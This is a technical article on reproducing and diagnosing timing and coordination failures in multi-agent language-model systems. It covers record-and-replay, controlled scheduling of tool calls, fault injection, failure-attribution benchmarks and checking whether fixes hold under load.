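When an agent receives the saved result of a successful write, the write itself isn't repeated. If the agent created a database record before the chosen step, it may look for that record during the live part of the replay and not find it. Luan and colleagues list three cases in which replay is safe: the later steps don't need the write, the engineer resets the environment and performs the write again, or a checkpoint restores the state. Their study included all 536 failures whether or not one of these conditions held, although 70 of the 200 tasks involved changing data. Some of SymTrace's misses may have occurred because writes weren't repeated.

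*DeltaBox* (Dong and Xu, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves an agent's files and running processes together and restores them to an earlier state in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. A snapshot of the sandbox doesn't cover an outside database or a live cluster, which need their own checkpoints.

The live part of a replay can also make a call that isn't in the record. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand how to handle such calls. The replay could stop, for example, or send them to a test copy of the service. Returning the nearest saved result would be risky, because the agent might act on an answer to a different question.

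Hosted models are harder to restore than files. Luan and colleagues recorded the name of the model they requested, but could not confirm which version the provider had served. If the provider updates the model after a failure, the live part of the replay uses a different model. Even if the model is unchanged, its output can vary with the provider's load unless the server is batch-invariant.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which describes a tool that replays runs to assign blame, reports how often the model chooses its original action again. An engineer could measure this rate soon after a failure by resending about a hundred recorded requests, then measure it again before each later set of replays. A clear drop would suggest that the model or its settings had changed.

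Changing a prompt invalidates its saved response, because the model might have answered the new prompt differently. Later saved responses become invalid too, because an agent's context carries earlier text forward. If an engineer rewrites the orchestrator's first instruction, SymTrace will stop at the first call. A repair to the prompt should therefore go in where the replay becomes live. If the repair changes the instructions that all fifty sub-agents receive at the start, almost nothing in the record is reusable and the engineer has to rerun the task.

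Small differences can have the same effect. If the system puts the current time in each prompt, the replay won't match unless the recorder also saves the time or ignores it in the comparison.

### Replaying many agents at once

No published test appears to show whether agent replay works when many agents run in parallel. Luan and colleagues did not vary the number of agents, and their replays reused an average of only about four steps. Chronicle's six incidents each involved a single agent.

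SymTrace would probably have trouble with fifty parallel agents. It checks calls against the recorded order but lets the system's own scheduler determine the actual order. Saved responses return almost at once, whereas the originals may have taken from a few seconds to a minute. Without those differences in waiting time, the agents may make their next calls in a different order. SymTrace would then stop with a mismatch, even if every agent repeated exactly what it did in the original run.

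One solution is to hold back each response until its turn in the recorded order. Another is to match each agent's calls separately. Everything agent A learned from the other agents reached it through tool results, messages or the orchestrator's instructions. If the recorder saved all of these, the engineer can replay A without running the other 49 agents and see how it came to write the old function name.

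Continuing live takes more preparation. Suppose the engineer wants to resume just before agent A writes main.py. A's context must contain version 7 of utils.py, the version A read, but the shared repository must contain version 8, which agent B wrote afterwards. The restored state must also respect the happens-before order, so if it includes an agent that has read version 8, it must also include B's write of that version.

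The engineer then has to decide what the other agents do. Leaving them stopped is simplest, but it removes any later interference. Replaying their recorded writes at the original points in the run keeps that interference and lets the engineer check whether a changed version of A would notice B's rename. However, B's actions stay the same even if A now does something that would have changed them.

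The replay covers only one interleaving. Agent A might check the version of utils.py and find that it has changed, because in the recorded run agent B wrote the file first. If B had written it just after the check, the same repair could have failed. To find that out, the engineer has to change the order deliberately.

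## Forcing the failure with only a few agents

An engineer who controls the order in which agents act may not need a large swarm to reproduce a fault. If the fault appears whenever two agents act in a particular order, the engineer can trigger it by running only those two agents in that order.

### Why stress tests miss timing faults

Testers often look for timing faults with a stress test, which runs a program repeatedly under heavy load in the hope that its threads will eventually run in the order that triggers the fault. The operating system chooses which thread runs next, so the test may repeat a few common orders thousands of times and never reach a rare one. If a run does fail, the tester doesn't know the order and can't easily repeat it.

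In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) ran six programs with known bugs a million times under heavy load, and three of the bugs never appeared. Running a swarm of agents that often would be too expensive.

### How CHESS chooses the order

CHESS is a Microsoft tool that takes over the choice of which thread runs next. Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues (2008), in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, explain how it searches:

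1. CHESS intercepts the calls that threads use to coordinate, such as taking a lock, and lets only one thread run at a time.
2. In the first run, each thread continues until it finishes or has to wait. CHESS records which thread ran at each point and which others could have run.
3. In each later run, CHESS repeats part of a recorded order and then makes a different choice. It favors orders with few forced switches, in which it stops a thread that could have continued.
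4. CHESS saves each order to disk, so a tester can repeat a failing one immediately.

One of CHESS's first successes was finding a bug in CCR, a Microsoft library for parallel programs. A nightly test had hung after passing for many months. When the researchers ran the test repeatedly without CHESS, it always passed. Under CHESS it failed in just over twenty seconds, on the 6,737th thread order it tried. One thread had signed up to process a set of tasks while another was cancelling them, and the failure required two forced switches between threads at exact points.

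CHESS found 27 bugs in eight systems. Testers had not known about 25 of them, and 21 of those had never shown up in months of stress tests. The other four had caused occasional failures that nobody could explain. CHESS reproduced these with fewer than ten threads and two forced switches, although the original stress tests mostly used many threads. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that most concurrency bugs depend on the order of a few steps in two threads.

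CHESS can't guarantee that a program has no timing faults. MIT's *L16* lecture notes on the tool give two reasons: CHESS explores only the tests that people supply, and it can't always repeat a run exactly.

### Random priorities with a guaranteed chance of success

Burckhardt and colleagues took a different approach. Their scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting. At a few randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to a lower priority than all the threads it hasn't yet demoted. In each run, the chance of triggering a given bug is at least

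$$\frac{1}{n\,k^{d-1}}.$$

Here $n$ is the maximum number of threads and $k$ is the maximum number of steps they take in total. The bug's depth, $d$, is the smallest number of ordering requirements enough to trigger it. If a thread fails whenever it uses some memory before another thread has set it up, the bug has a depth of 1. Most atomicity violations have a depth of 2, because another thread's action has to come after one step and before the next.

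The formula follows from the random choices the scheduler has to get right. The thread that has to wait gets the lowest starting priority with probability $1/n$. The scheduler also has to change priorities at $d-1$ particular steps, and it picks each of them with probability $1/k$.

The measured rates were often far above this minimum, because many bugs have more than one way to occur. The table shows four of the six programs:

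| Program | Stress test | Random pauses | Random priorities | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 | 0% | 0% | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 0% | 0% | 16.4% | 0.002% |

### The six possible orders of the canary run

The canary incident is small enough to check every order by hand. Agent A lists the services and then repairs the ones on its list. Agent B reads an image and then creates the canary from it. If each agent's two steps stay in sequence, there are six ways to combine them:

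| Order | Canary's final image |
|---|---|
| A lists, A repairs, B reads, B creates | Good |
| B reads, B creates, A lists, A repairs | Good |
| A lists, B reads, B creates, A repairs (the measured run) | Bad |
| A lists, B reads, A repairs, B creates | Bad |
| B reads, A lists, B creates, A repairs | Bad |
| B reads, A lists, A repairs, B creates | Bad |

Both serial orders succeed, and all four orders in which the agents overlap fail. A small test may miss this fault because one agent finishes before the other starts. At high load, overlaps become much more frequent because more agents are active at once and each may take longer. An engineer can cause the same failure with two agents by making them overlap on purpose.

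The count assumes that neither agent rereads the shared state before it finishes. A could instead list the services again after its repairs and fix any still on the bad image. If that check counts as one step, there are ten possible orders, and only two fail. In both, B reads before the repair and creates the canary after the check. A's actual closing check did not repair the canary.

The bug has a depth of 2, because A must list before B creates and B must read before A repairs. With two agents and four steps in total, Burckhardt and colleagues' formula guarantees that random priorities have at least a 1 in 8 chance of triggering the bug in each run, and the actual chance is 1 in 4. Flipping a coin to choose the next agent at each step would work better here, triggering it half the time. Random priorities are more useful when one agent has to get far ahead of another. If a fault needs one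 agent to make twenty calls before the other makes any, coin flips would produce that order about once in a million runs, while random priorities would produce it in about half.

### How quickly the orders multiply

Checking every order soon becomes impractical. Two agents with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and testing them all at one run per minute would take about 128 days. Three agents with ten steps each have about 5.55 trillion possible orders.

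Limiting the number of forced switches makes the search practical:

| Agents, with ten steps each | All orders | At most one forced switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184,756 | 20 |
| 3 | About 5.55 trillion | 168 |

The canary fault needs only one forced switch. The engineer pauses A after it lists the services, lets B finish, and then lets A continue. If the agents took the same steps every time, trying all 20 orders would always reveal the fault. Faults like the one in CCR need two forced switches, which raises the number of orders for two agents to 182.

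Random search also works better with fewer agents. With two agents that take ten steps each, each run is guaranteed at least a 1 in 40 chance of triggering a bug of depth 2, so about 120 runs give a 95 percent chance of triggering it. With fifty such agents, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 in 25,000, and reaching the same 95 percent could take about 75,000 runs.

### Why to switch agents at tool calls

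A thread may execute millions of instructions, but most affect only its own data. Burckhardt and colleagues showed that switching threads before one of these has the same effect as switching before the next operation visible to other threads, so they switched only at those operations. This made $k$ much smaller.

For an agent, the corresponding operations are tool calls. Lyu and colleagues describe them as the only channel through which an agent observes or changes shared state. An agent can't affect the others while it is generating text, so one that generates 50,000 tokens and makes ten tool calls has ten useful switching points.

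Some calls are too large to count as one step. A command that runs a test suite may read hundreds of files over several minutes, and another agent can change some of them partway through. The engineer can split such a command into smaller ones, or treat it as one step and accept that the search will miss faults inside it. The search also needs switching points for any messages that reach agents without a tool call.

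### Controlling the order with a gateway

An engineer could apply the same method to agents by passing their tool calls through a gateway, a program that can hold each call before it runs:

1. The engineer uses the record to choose two or three agents that touched the same items, then restores the shared state to what it was before they started.
2. The agents begin their original tasks. The gateway holds every tool call and every message between them.
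3. When each agent has sent a call or finished, the gateway releases one call, waits for it to take effect and returns the result. That agent then continues to its next call.
4. If a request to the model exactly matches a recorded one, the agent receives the recorded response. Otherwise the request goes to the live model. Searches and other outside services work the same way, but calls that touch shared state always run on a test copy, because the new order may change their results.
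5. When all the agents have finished, the engineer checks the final state and saves any order that failed.

To force the canary failure, the gateway would release A's listing, hold A's repair, release B's two calls and then release the repair. The agents would not need to run at any particular speed.

The engineer can skip most orders that differ only in when the agents touch unrelated items. CHESS does this by comparing each run's happens-before order with those of earlier runs. If every agent is waiting for a lock or a message from another, the gateway has found a deadlock.

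The gateway may also produce an order that would almost never occur in production, for example by holding a call for an hour. The engineer can judge how likely the forced order is by comparing it with the times in the original record. Holding calls can trigger timeouts, so the engineer needs to lengthen them during the test.

### When a new order changes what the agents do

The main difficulty is that an agent's later steps depend on what it has read. Suppose the engineer has recorded the failing canary run and now tries having A repair the services before B reads the image. B then sees the good image, so its next prompt no longer matches the record and the live model has to respond. B will probably still create the canary, but it might inspect another service first or decide that the task needs more information.

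CHESS sometimes has a similar problem when a thread departs from the saved order. It then stops following that order, lets the test finish and tries again. CHESS is designed on the assumption that such departures are unusual, whereas agents would depart from the plan all the time.

The engineer can make the plan less strict by specifying only the order of the important steps. For the canary, the gateway needs only two rules: A lists before B creates, and B reads before A repairs. The agents can make any other calls in between. If an agent never makes one of the calls in the rules, the run hasn't tested the order, and the engineer should count it separately from the runs that passed.

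Each order also needs several runs, because the model's sampling can change the result. If the forced order fails in eight of ten runs and a serial order fails in none of ten, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Both sets of runs should go through the gateway so its delays affect them equally.

Burckhardt and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply directly to agents either, because it requires a program to behave the same way whenever its inputs and the order of its steps are the same. An engineer could come close to this by giving each agent a fixed random seed on a batch-invariant server. If seeds are chosen at random for each run and only a fifth of them lead the agents into a situation where the bug can occur, the guaranteed chance of triggering the bug in a run is a fifth of the formula's value.

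### Whether a tool like this exists

No published tool appears to control the order of live agents' tool calls and search for orders that cause failures, but several projects have built parts of one.

Khan used a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps in a simplified design. It found examples of four kinds of conflict, each involving two agents, at most two shared items and at most four operations. Khan also ran simple programs without a language model through 1,000 schedules designed to cause conflicts. The versions without a safeguard failed every time, and the versions with one never failed. Forcing the order of steps can therefore test a safeguard reliably, but these programs' steps were fixed in advance.

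*RECEIPT* (2026) applies model checking to a protocol for agents that send commands to running programs. Without its safety rules, the protocol violated five of seven required properties. Tests with real processes then reproduced four of the seven forbidden orderings, again without a language model.

Other tools address related problems. *REINS* (2026) does the reverse, using language-model agents to guide the scheduling of threads in ordinary programs. *FLARE* (2026) tests multi-agent systems by fuzzing, which means trying many varied inputs. According to *FLARE*, no known work formally describes the range of behavior such systems can show. Without such a description, an engineer can count the orders a search has tried but can't say what share of possible behavior they cover.

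*AgentCheck* (2026) describes an existing gateway for single agents, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, records each call and can change the response. To force the failure with several agents, the gateway would also need to hold their calls and release them in a chosen order.

### Injecting faults that load would cause

Some failures that appear when many agents run in parallel come from late, missing or incomplete results, and changing the order of calls won't reproduce them. The engineer can reproduce these failures with a few agents by injecting the fault directly, for example by having the gateway return an empty list to one of two agents.

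AgentCheck's tests suggest that agents handle obvious errors much better than bad data. Across five combinations of model and agent design, they passed 92 percent of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48 percent of tests with poor-quality data.

The largest study of this kind is *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, including using websites, fixing code and doing office work. The agent teams had three structures and used three models. The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents, or replaced them with old ones.

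Of the 15,882 runs in the main experiment that received a fault, 80.2 percent failed. The researchers deliberately damaged important messages, so this rate doesn't estimate how often production systems fail. Their success test could also be strict. One run with a correct final answer counted as a failure because the message had lost three required pieces of evidence.

The study is more informative about which failures are easy to miss. Zhou and colleagues called a failure silent if the run continued without any immediate sign of a problem:

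| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Final evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

An engineer who injects only timeouts and lost messages would therefore miss the faults that agents are most likely to accept without flagging them. Network faults are also a poor substitute. When the researchers disturbed the network instead of the messages, in 36 percent of the runs they could detect no effect on what the agents received.

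The structure of the team mattered more than the model. Teams with a single path for evidence succeeded in about 3 percent of runs with faults, compared with 53 percent for teams that also sent the evidence directly to the final agent. The extra path helped only if the fault occurred after the two paths split.

Reading data again also helped agents recover. In one set of website tasks, 110 runs lost a result while the agent was still browsing. In 82 of them, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. An agent that rereads shared state could recover from a forced order in the same way, so a passing run doesn't prove that the order is harmless.

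Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected a wider range of faults. Their 15 types include mistakes within one agent, such as forgetting part of a conversation, and problems between agents, such as conflicting instructions. They tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, both now superseded, and measured how many of the tasks that each system had solved without a fault it could still solve with one. The results for MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes code, varied widely:

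| What the researchers changed | Example | Tasks still solved |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's role | It must trust another agent completely | 0% |
| The task description | Its requirements conflict | At most 13.7% |
| An agent's plan | The plan can't work | 44 to 56% |
| The routing of messages | The same message arrives many times | More than 93% |

The high score in the last row is weak evidence that communication problems are mostly harmless, because it comes only from MetaGPT, which removes duplicate messages automatically. The other two systems had no communication module to test. The routing faults repeated messages or sent them to the wrong agent. None of them let one agent change something between another agent's read and its write, so the score provides little evidence about conflicts over shared state.

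A stronger model wasn't always safer. In Table-Critic, a system in which one agent checks another's answers, the researchers told the checking agent to trust everything it received. The system then solved 6 percent of its tasks with GPT-5 and 71 percent with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored the instruction.

Each task ran only once per condition, so some of the losses could be due to chance. Camel, the third system, solved at most 38 percent of its tasks even without a fault, and might have failed some of those on a second attempt. An engineer should run each task as many times without the fault as with it.

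Fault injection can also help with timing, since delaying A's repair gives B more time to read the bad image. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can already inject such delays, and they plan to add coordination faults. But a delay only makes it more likely that B reads the image before A repairs it. If B is slow in the same run, A may still finish first, whereas a gateway would hold A's repair until B had read the image.

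## Locating the step or interaction that caused the failure

Before an engineer can force a failure with two or three agents, they have to identify those agents in a run that may have involved fifty. Most research on this problem is about failure attribution, which means using the trace of a failed run to identify the agent and the step responsible.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the target as a decisive error. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$ of a run $\tau$, and let $Z$ be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with that mistake corrected, the mistake is decisive when

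$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. The definition applies only when exactly one agent acts at each step, so it does not cover agents that run in parallel.

### Asking a model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 labeled failures from real runs on questions that need web searches and files. Some failures came from Magentic-One, and the rest came from agent teams that an algorithm designed for each question. Three experts spent about 84 hours deciding which agent and step caused each failure.

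GPT-4o, tested on the same task, named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time when it was given the whole trace at once. It was better at finding the right step when it was given the trace one step at a time, but still found it in only 14.2 percent of cases. On traces of more than about 90 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

Later methods are better at locating the failure. *RAFFLES* (2025) describes a judge model that revises its answer after other models assess its reasoning. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which works backward from the wrong answer. It maps which steps used information from earlier ones, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and picks up to four suspect steps. A model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

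| Method | Right step, Magentic-One | Right step, algorithm-designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Best original method, without the correct answer | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| *RAFFLES* | 27.6% | 51.6% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% |

Liao and colleagues present EMFA as the most accurate method so far, but they don't compare it with RAFFLES. Their results differ by about three traces out of 58 in the first column and two out of 126 in the second, so neither method is clearly better. The traces in the second column have at most ten steps, so they are a poor guide to runs that last for hours. Both results also come from older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

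### How far to trust the labels

Part of the difficulty is that some labels are uncertain. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans in one session, and each plan had its own error. In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53 percent of the clear labels and 7 percent of the uncertain ones.

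Other benchmarks contain shortcuts that let a simple rule find the faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always blaming the last step was right 88 and 96 percent of the time on two sets of traces from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a set of traces with injected errors in which the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Picking the last step with written reasoning found the error 99.7 percent of the time.

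Benchmarks also differ in how they define the cause of a failure. Suppose a sub-agent finds the wrong report at step 10, and the orchestrator submits it unchecked at step 40. Under Who&When's definition, the cause would be step 10, because correcting it would have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the first one after which failure is inevitable, which would be step 40. Two methods that disagree may therefore both be right, and an engineer may want to repair both steps.

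### Changing a step and running the rest again

A judgment about what would have happened is only a hypothesis. DoVer tests it by repeating the run with a change:

1. A model splits the trace into separate attempts, each starting with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model suggests a faulty step and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction there.
3. The system restores the run to that step, applies the edit and continues live. It does this three times for each edit.

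Ma and colleagues used real GPT-4o runs of Magentic-One on web tasks and of a team built with the AG2 framework on mathematics problems. The edited reruns succeeded about 18 percent of the time on the Who&When tasks, 27.5 percent on a set of easier web tasks, and 49 percent on the mathematics problems.

On the Who&When tasks, about 60 percent of the hypotheses remained undecided, often because a sub-agent did not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. Editing an instruction can't test a hypothesis that depends on an ability the sub-agent lacks.

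Causal Agent Replay, the tool Shah describes, can test a step without a suggested correction. It keeps every action before that step, has the model decide the step again, and lets the run continue. After many repetitions, it reports how much the failure rate changed, with a confidence interval.

Redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one, so a harmless first step can appear responsible only because the agent got another chance at the bad step that followed. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference. The method found the right step in a synthetic three-step example, but Shah has tested its accuracy only on small artificial models whose causes were known in advance.

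*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faulty step, applies a patch designed for that error in a rerun, and reconsiders its diagnosis based on whether the outcome changed. On four benchmarks of multi-step reasoning, it was more accurate than other methods using the same judge model, with the largest gain on structured traces of tool use.

### Separating a cause from a lucky rerun

An agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody changes anything. In Luan and colleagues' study of SymTrace, complete reruns fixed about 7 percent of failures, and the rate can be much higher.

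Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this directly. They took 62 recurring failures of single agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action for each. The researchers restored the run to the chosen step and continued it five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action. The effect of the replacement is the difference between the two success rates:

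$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{successes with the change}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes without it}}{5}.$$

Grok 4.7 performed best, with an average effect of 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7 percent succeeded.

Some common rules for identifying the responsible step are unsafe because a failed run can succeed when it is rerun unchanged. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If unchanged reruns succeed 27.7 percent of the time, five replacements that have no effect would still produce at least one success about 80 percent of the time.

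The unchanged reruns must also start at the same step as the changed ones. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, an agent's email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Most models replaced the email at step 43, and seven of these replacements raised the success rate from one in five to five in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. None of its five reruns succeeded, but three of the five unchanged reruns from step 42 did.

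Five runs per branch are enough for an average over many failures, but they give little evidence about a single step. If three of the ten runs succeed and the change makes no difference, all three successes will fall in the same branch about one time in six. The engineer may need about 26 runs per branch, as in the comparison of different kinds of observation.

Some failures have no single step that caused them. *Before the Fall* describes a method that compares the failure rate from a point partway through a run with the rate from the start. The researchers applied it to 25 natural failures of small models using tools. In five, the agent tended to fail the task from the start, and seven gave unstable results. In the other 13, failure became more likely at a later point.

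A rerun can also mislead if the restored state is incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed the differences.

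Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed this fault, so the engineer should also compare an unchanged continuation with the recorded run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of how often restored runs match the originals for any of the methods they reviewed, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay.

### Predicting the effect without a rerun

Testing every event this way takes many replays. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict which events would matter most. To create the training data, they removed events from recorded traces and replayed the rest to measure the effect. The model learned to rank events using 13 features, such as how central an event was in the flow of messages and whether it contained new information. Once trained, it can rank events without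 replays or a language model.

The main measure was the share of the most influential events that appeared in the predictor's top five. An earlier version, which gave each feature one fixed weight, found 73 percent. The new version found 93 percent on families of traces absent from its training data. Random choice found 45 percent, and a method that used about 12 replays per trace found 91 percent.

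These results are less relevant to production than they may appear, because most of the 37 trace families were adapted from datasets of questions, arithmetic, summaries and short programs, and the replays always gave the same result for the same change. On traces from a live but very small model, the predictor's ranking had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects. The researchers also trained a similar model on Who&When, where it found the right step in 24 percent of the Magentic-One traces and 37 percent of the others.

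The methods test different changes, so they can find different causes:

| Method | What changes | Source of the traces |
|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The orchestrator's plan or instruction | Real runs on web and mathematics tasks |
| Causal Agent Replay | One decision, drawn again | Small synthetic models |
| REFLECT | The suspected error, with a specific patch | Benchmarks of multi-step reasoning |
| ReplayRCA | One action | Real agents in a simulated shop |
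| Zero-replay prediction | One event, removed in the training replays | Mostly adapted datasets |

None of these methods changes the order in which two agents act.

### When no single step is to blame

Some failures require two bad decisions. Shah tested an artificial example in which the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the model redoes it. Redoing only one step cuts the failure rate from 100 to 30 percent, an effect of 70 points. The effects of redoing each step alone add up to 140 points, but redoing both lowers the rate by only 91 points, to 9 percent.

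The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, resolves this by averaging each step's effect over both orders of redrawing. Redrawing a step first lowers the rate by 70 points, and redrawing it second lowers it by 21, from 30 to 9 percent. Each step's average is 45.5 points, and the two averages add up to the full drop of 91 points. Shah's program estimated 44 points for one step and 45 for the other.

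Conflicts over shared state are harder to trace to a single step because each agent's decision can be reasonable. In the utils.py example, agent A called the function by its old name, which was correct for the version it had read, and agent B renamed the function because its task required it. Neither agent made a mistake, so strictly speaking, the run contains no decisive error.

An annotator who had to name a single step as the cause could defend choosing either agent's, because the run would have succeeded if A had made the correct call or if B had not renamed the function. Under the rule that the earliest error is the cause, B would be at fault only because it wrote first.

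Redrawing the decisions doesn't help either. If A makes its choice again with the same outdated file in its context, it will probably write the same call. If the other agents also continue live, they may act in a different order, and the failure may disappear whichever step the engineer redraws. An engineer who looks only at the outcome could then blame a step that had nothing to do with the conflict.

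Existing benchmarks provide almost no evidence about failures among agents running in parallel. Who&When assumes that agents take turns, Ma and colleagues excluded traces in which agents ran asynchronously, and ReplayRCA uses one agent at a time.

### Searching for the conflicting pair

For these failures, the engineer can look for two actions whose order matters. No published study appears to have tested the full search on live agents, but a record with version numbers and a gateway that controls tool calls would make it possible:

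1. For each change an agent made, list the items it had read and the version of each.
2. Flag every read whose item another agent changed before the first agent's own change took effect. The suspected pair is the read and the other agent's write.
3. Add any correction that reached an agent after it had acted.
4. Start with the pairs connected to whatever is wrong in the final state.
5. Restore the earlier state and run the two agents through the gateway. In one branch, force the recorded order. In the other, reverse the pair, so that the write comes before the read or the correction before the action.
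6. Repeat both branches and compare their failure rates.

In the utils.py example, step 2 flags A's read of version 7 and B's write of version 8. If B's write comes first, A reads the new name and the failure should disappear.

In the canary incident, the check flags A's list of services, because B added the canary before A made its repairs. It doesn't flag B's read of the bad image, because A repaired that image only after B had copied it. To find that read, the engineer would also have to look for reads whose items changed later in the run. Those are far more common and usually harmless, so they belong at the end of the engineer's list.

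| Pair | Recorded order | Canary after reversing only this pair |
|---|---|---|
| A lists the services, B creates the canary | List first | Good |
| B reads the image, A repairs it | Read first | Good |

Reversing either pair prevents the whole failure, as with Shah's two bad decisions. Because preventing either order is enough, the engineer doesn't need to decide which agent was at fault and can start on a repair after finding one of the two pairs.

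Step 4 should prioritize pairs rather than discard them. Tracing backward from the bad canary leads to B's read of the image but not to A's list, because A never touched the canary. Happens-before order can show what influenced the wrong result, but it can't identify an action that should have corrected the result and didn't.

Both branches need the gateway, because if the engineer forced only the reversed order and let the other branch run freely, the conflict might not occur in either. Reversing an unrelated pair with similar delays also helps, as a control. If the failure disappears then too, the extra waiting may have prevented it.

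### The cost for fifty agents

Suppose fifty agents take 200 steps each, for a total of 10,000 steps. Testing one change to each step, by rerunning from that point five times with the change and five times without it, would take 100,000 reruns. Each rerun would cover half of the original run on average, so the agents would take about 500 million steps.

The computing time needed to test every event with reruns grows with the square of the number of events, because a longer run has more events to test and each rerun takes longer. Doubling the number of agents would roughly quadruple the computing time. The tests would also produce many false alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, testing 10,000 harmless events could flag about 500 by chance.

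Reading the trace takes less compute, but the trace may be too long for a model to read at once. At 1,000 tokens per step, a 10,000-step trace contains 10 million tokens. *SAFARI* notes that long multi-agent traces can exceed even the largest context windows, and it gives the judge model tools to search the trace in parts. This search may still miss a conflict between a read and a write if they are in different agents' traces and nothing in the text connects them.

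The 10,000 events form about 50 million pairs, but the engineer has to test only those flagged by the version check, an ordinary program that goes through the record once. If it flags 40 pairs, running the two agents involved in each pair ten times in the recorded order and ten times in the reversed order takes 800 small runs, or at most 320,000 steps. About two harmless pairs could still appear significant by chance, so the engineer should retest the apparent causes with fresh runs.

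An engineer can use records of other runs to decide which pairs to test first. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes FAMAS, a method that ranks agents by how their activity differs between failed and successful runs. Conflicts could be ranked the same way. A conflict over utils.py that appears in 18 of 20 failed runs and 2 of 20 successful ones would be a good one to test first. The reversal test is still necessary because busy runs may have more conflicts but fail more often for another reason, such as overload.

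If no pair reproduces the failure on its own, the failure may depend on three or more agents. The engineer can then rerun the whole team and force the safe order for half of the flagged pairs at once. If the failure disappears, at least one pair in that half is necessary for it, and the engineer can divide that half again. Forty pairs would take about six rounds. With ten runs in each branch, the search would take 120 full runs, or about 1.2 million steps.

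## Proving that a repair works at full load

After an engineer has identified which actions collided and changed the system, one clean run proves little, because fixes for timing faults are often wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. They found that 39 percent of fixes for concurrency bugs were wrong, compared with at least 15 to 24 percent of sampled fixes for all bugs found after release.

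### Changes that only hide the fault

| What the engineer does | Why the failure seems to stop | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the task | The order or the model's sampling was luckier | Run the old version just as many times |
| Adds a log line or an approval step | The delay changes which agent acts first | Force the recorded order through the gateway |
| Runs fewer agents | Fewer pairs can collide | Restore the fan-out with the same total work |
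| Makes the system reject conflicting writes | Some work never takes effect | Count the completed parts |

In Luan and colleagues' study, about 7 percent of the failures were fixed by rerunning alone. A success on the second attempt could therefore happen without the repair, so the repaired version needs to be compared with reruns of the old one.

An approval step can look like a repair if the person approving actions lets one agent finish before the next starts. In the canary workload, every watched run might then end with the right image. The gateway can still force the order in which the agents acted during the incident. If the canary ends up on the bad image again, the approval step only made that order less likely.

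Running fewer agents may be a sensible stopgap, but it doesn't remove the fault. In the earlier example, going from fifty agents to twenty lowers the failure rate from 71 to 17 percent. At that lower rate, ten runs in a row would all succeed about 15 percent of the time without any repair.

Rejected writes are easier to overlook. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had agents cancel and modify the same shop orders. Without protection, four agents committed an average of three conflicting changes per run, and eight agents committed seven. A method that rejected outdated writes let no conflicting changes through, but it rejected an average of three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Conflicts were as frequent as before, so the engineer still has to check that an agent redid the rejected work.

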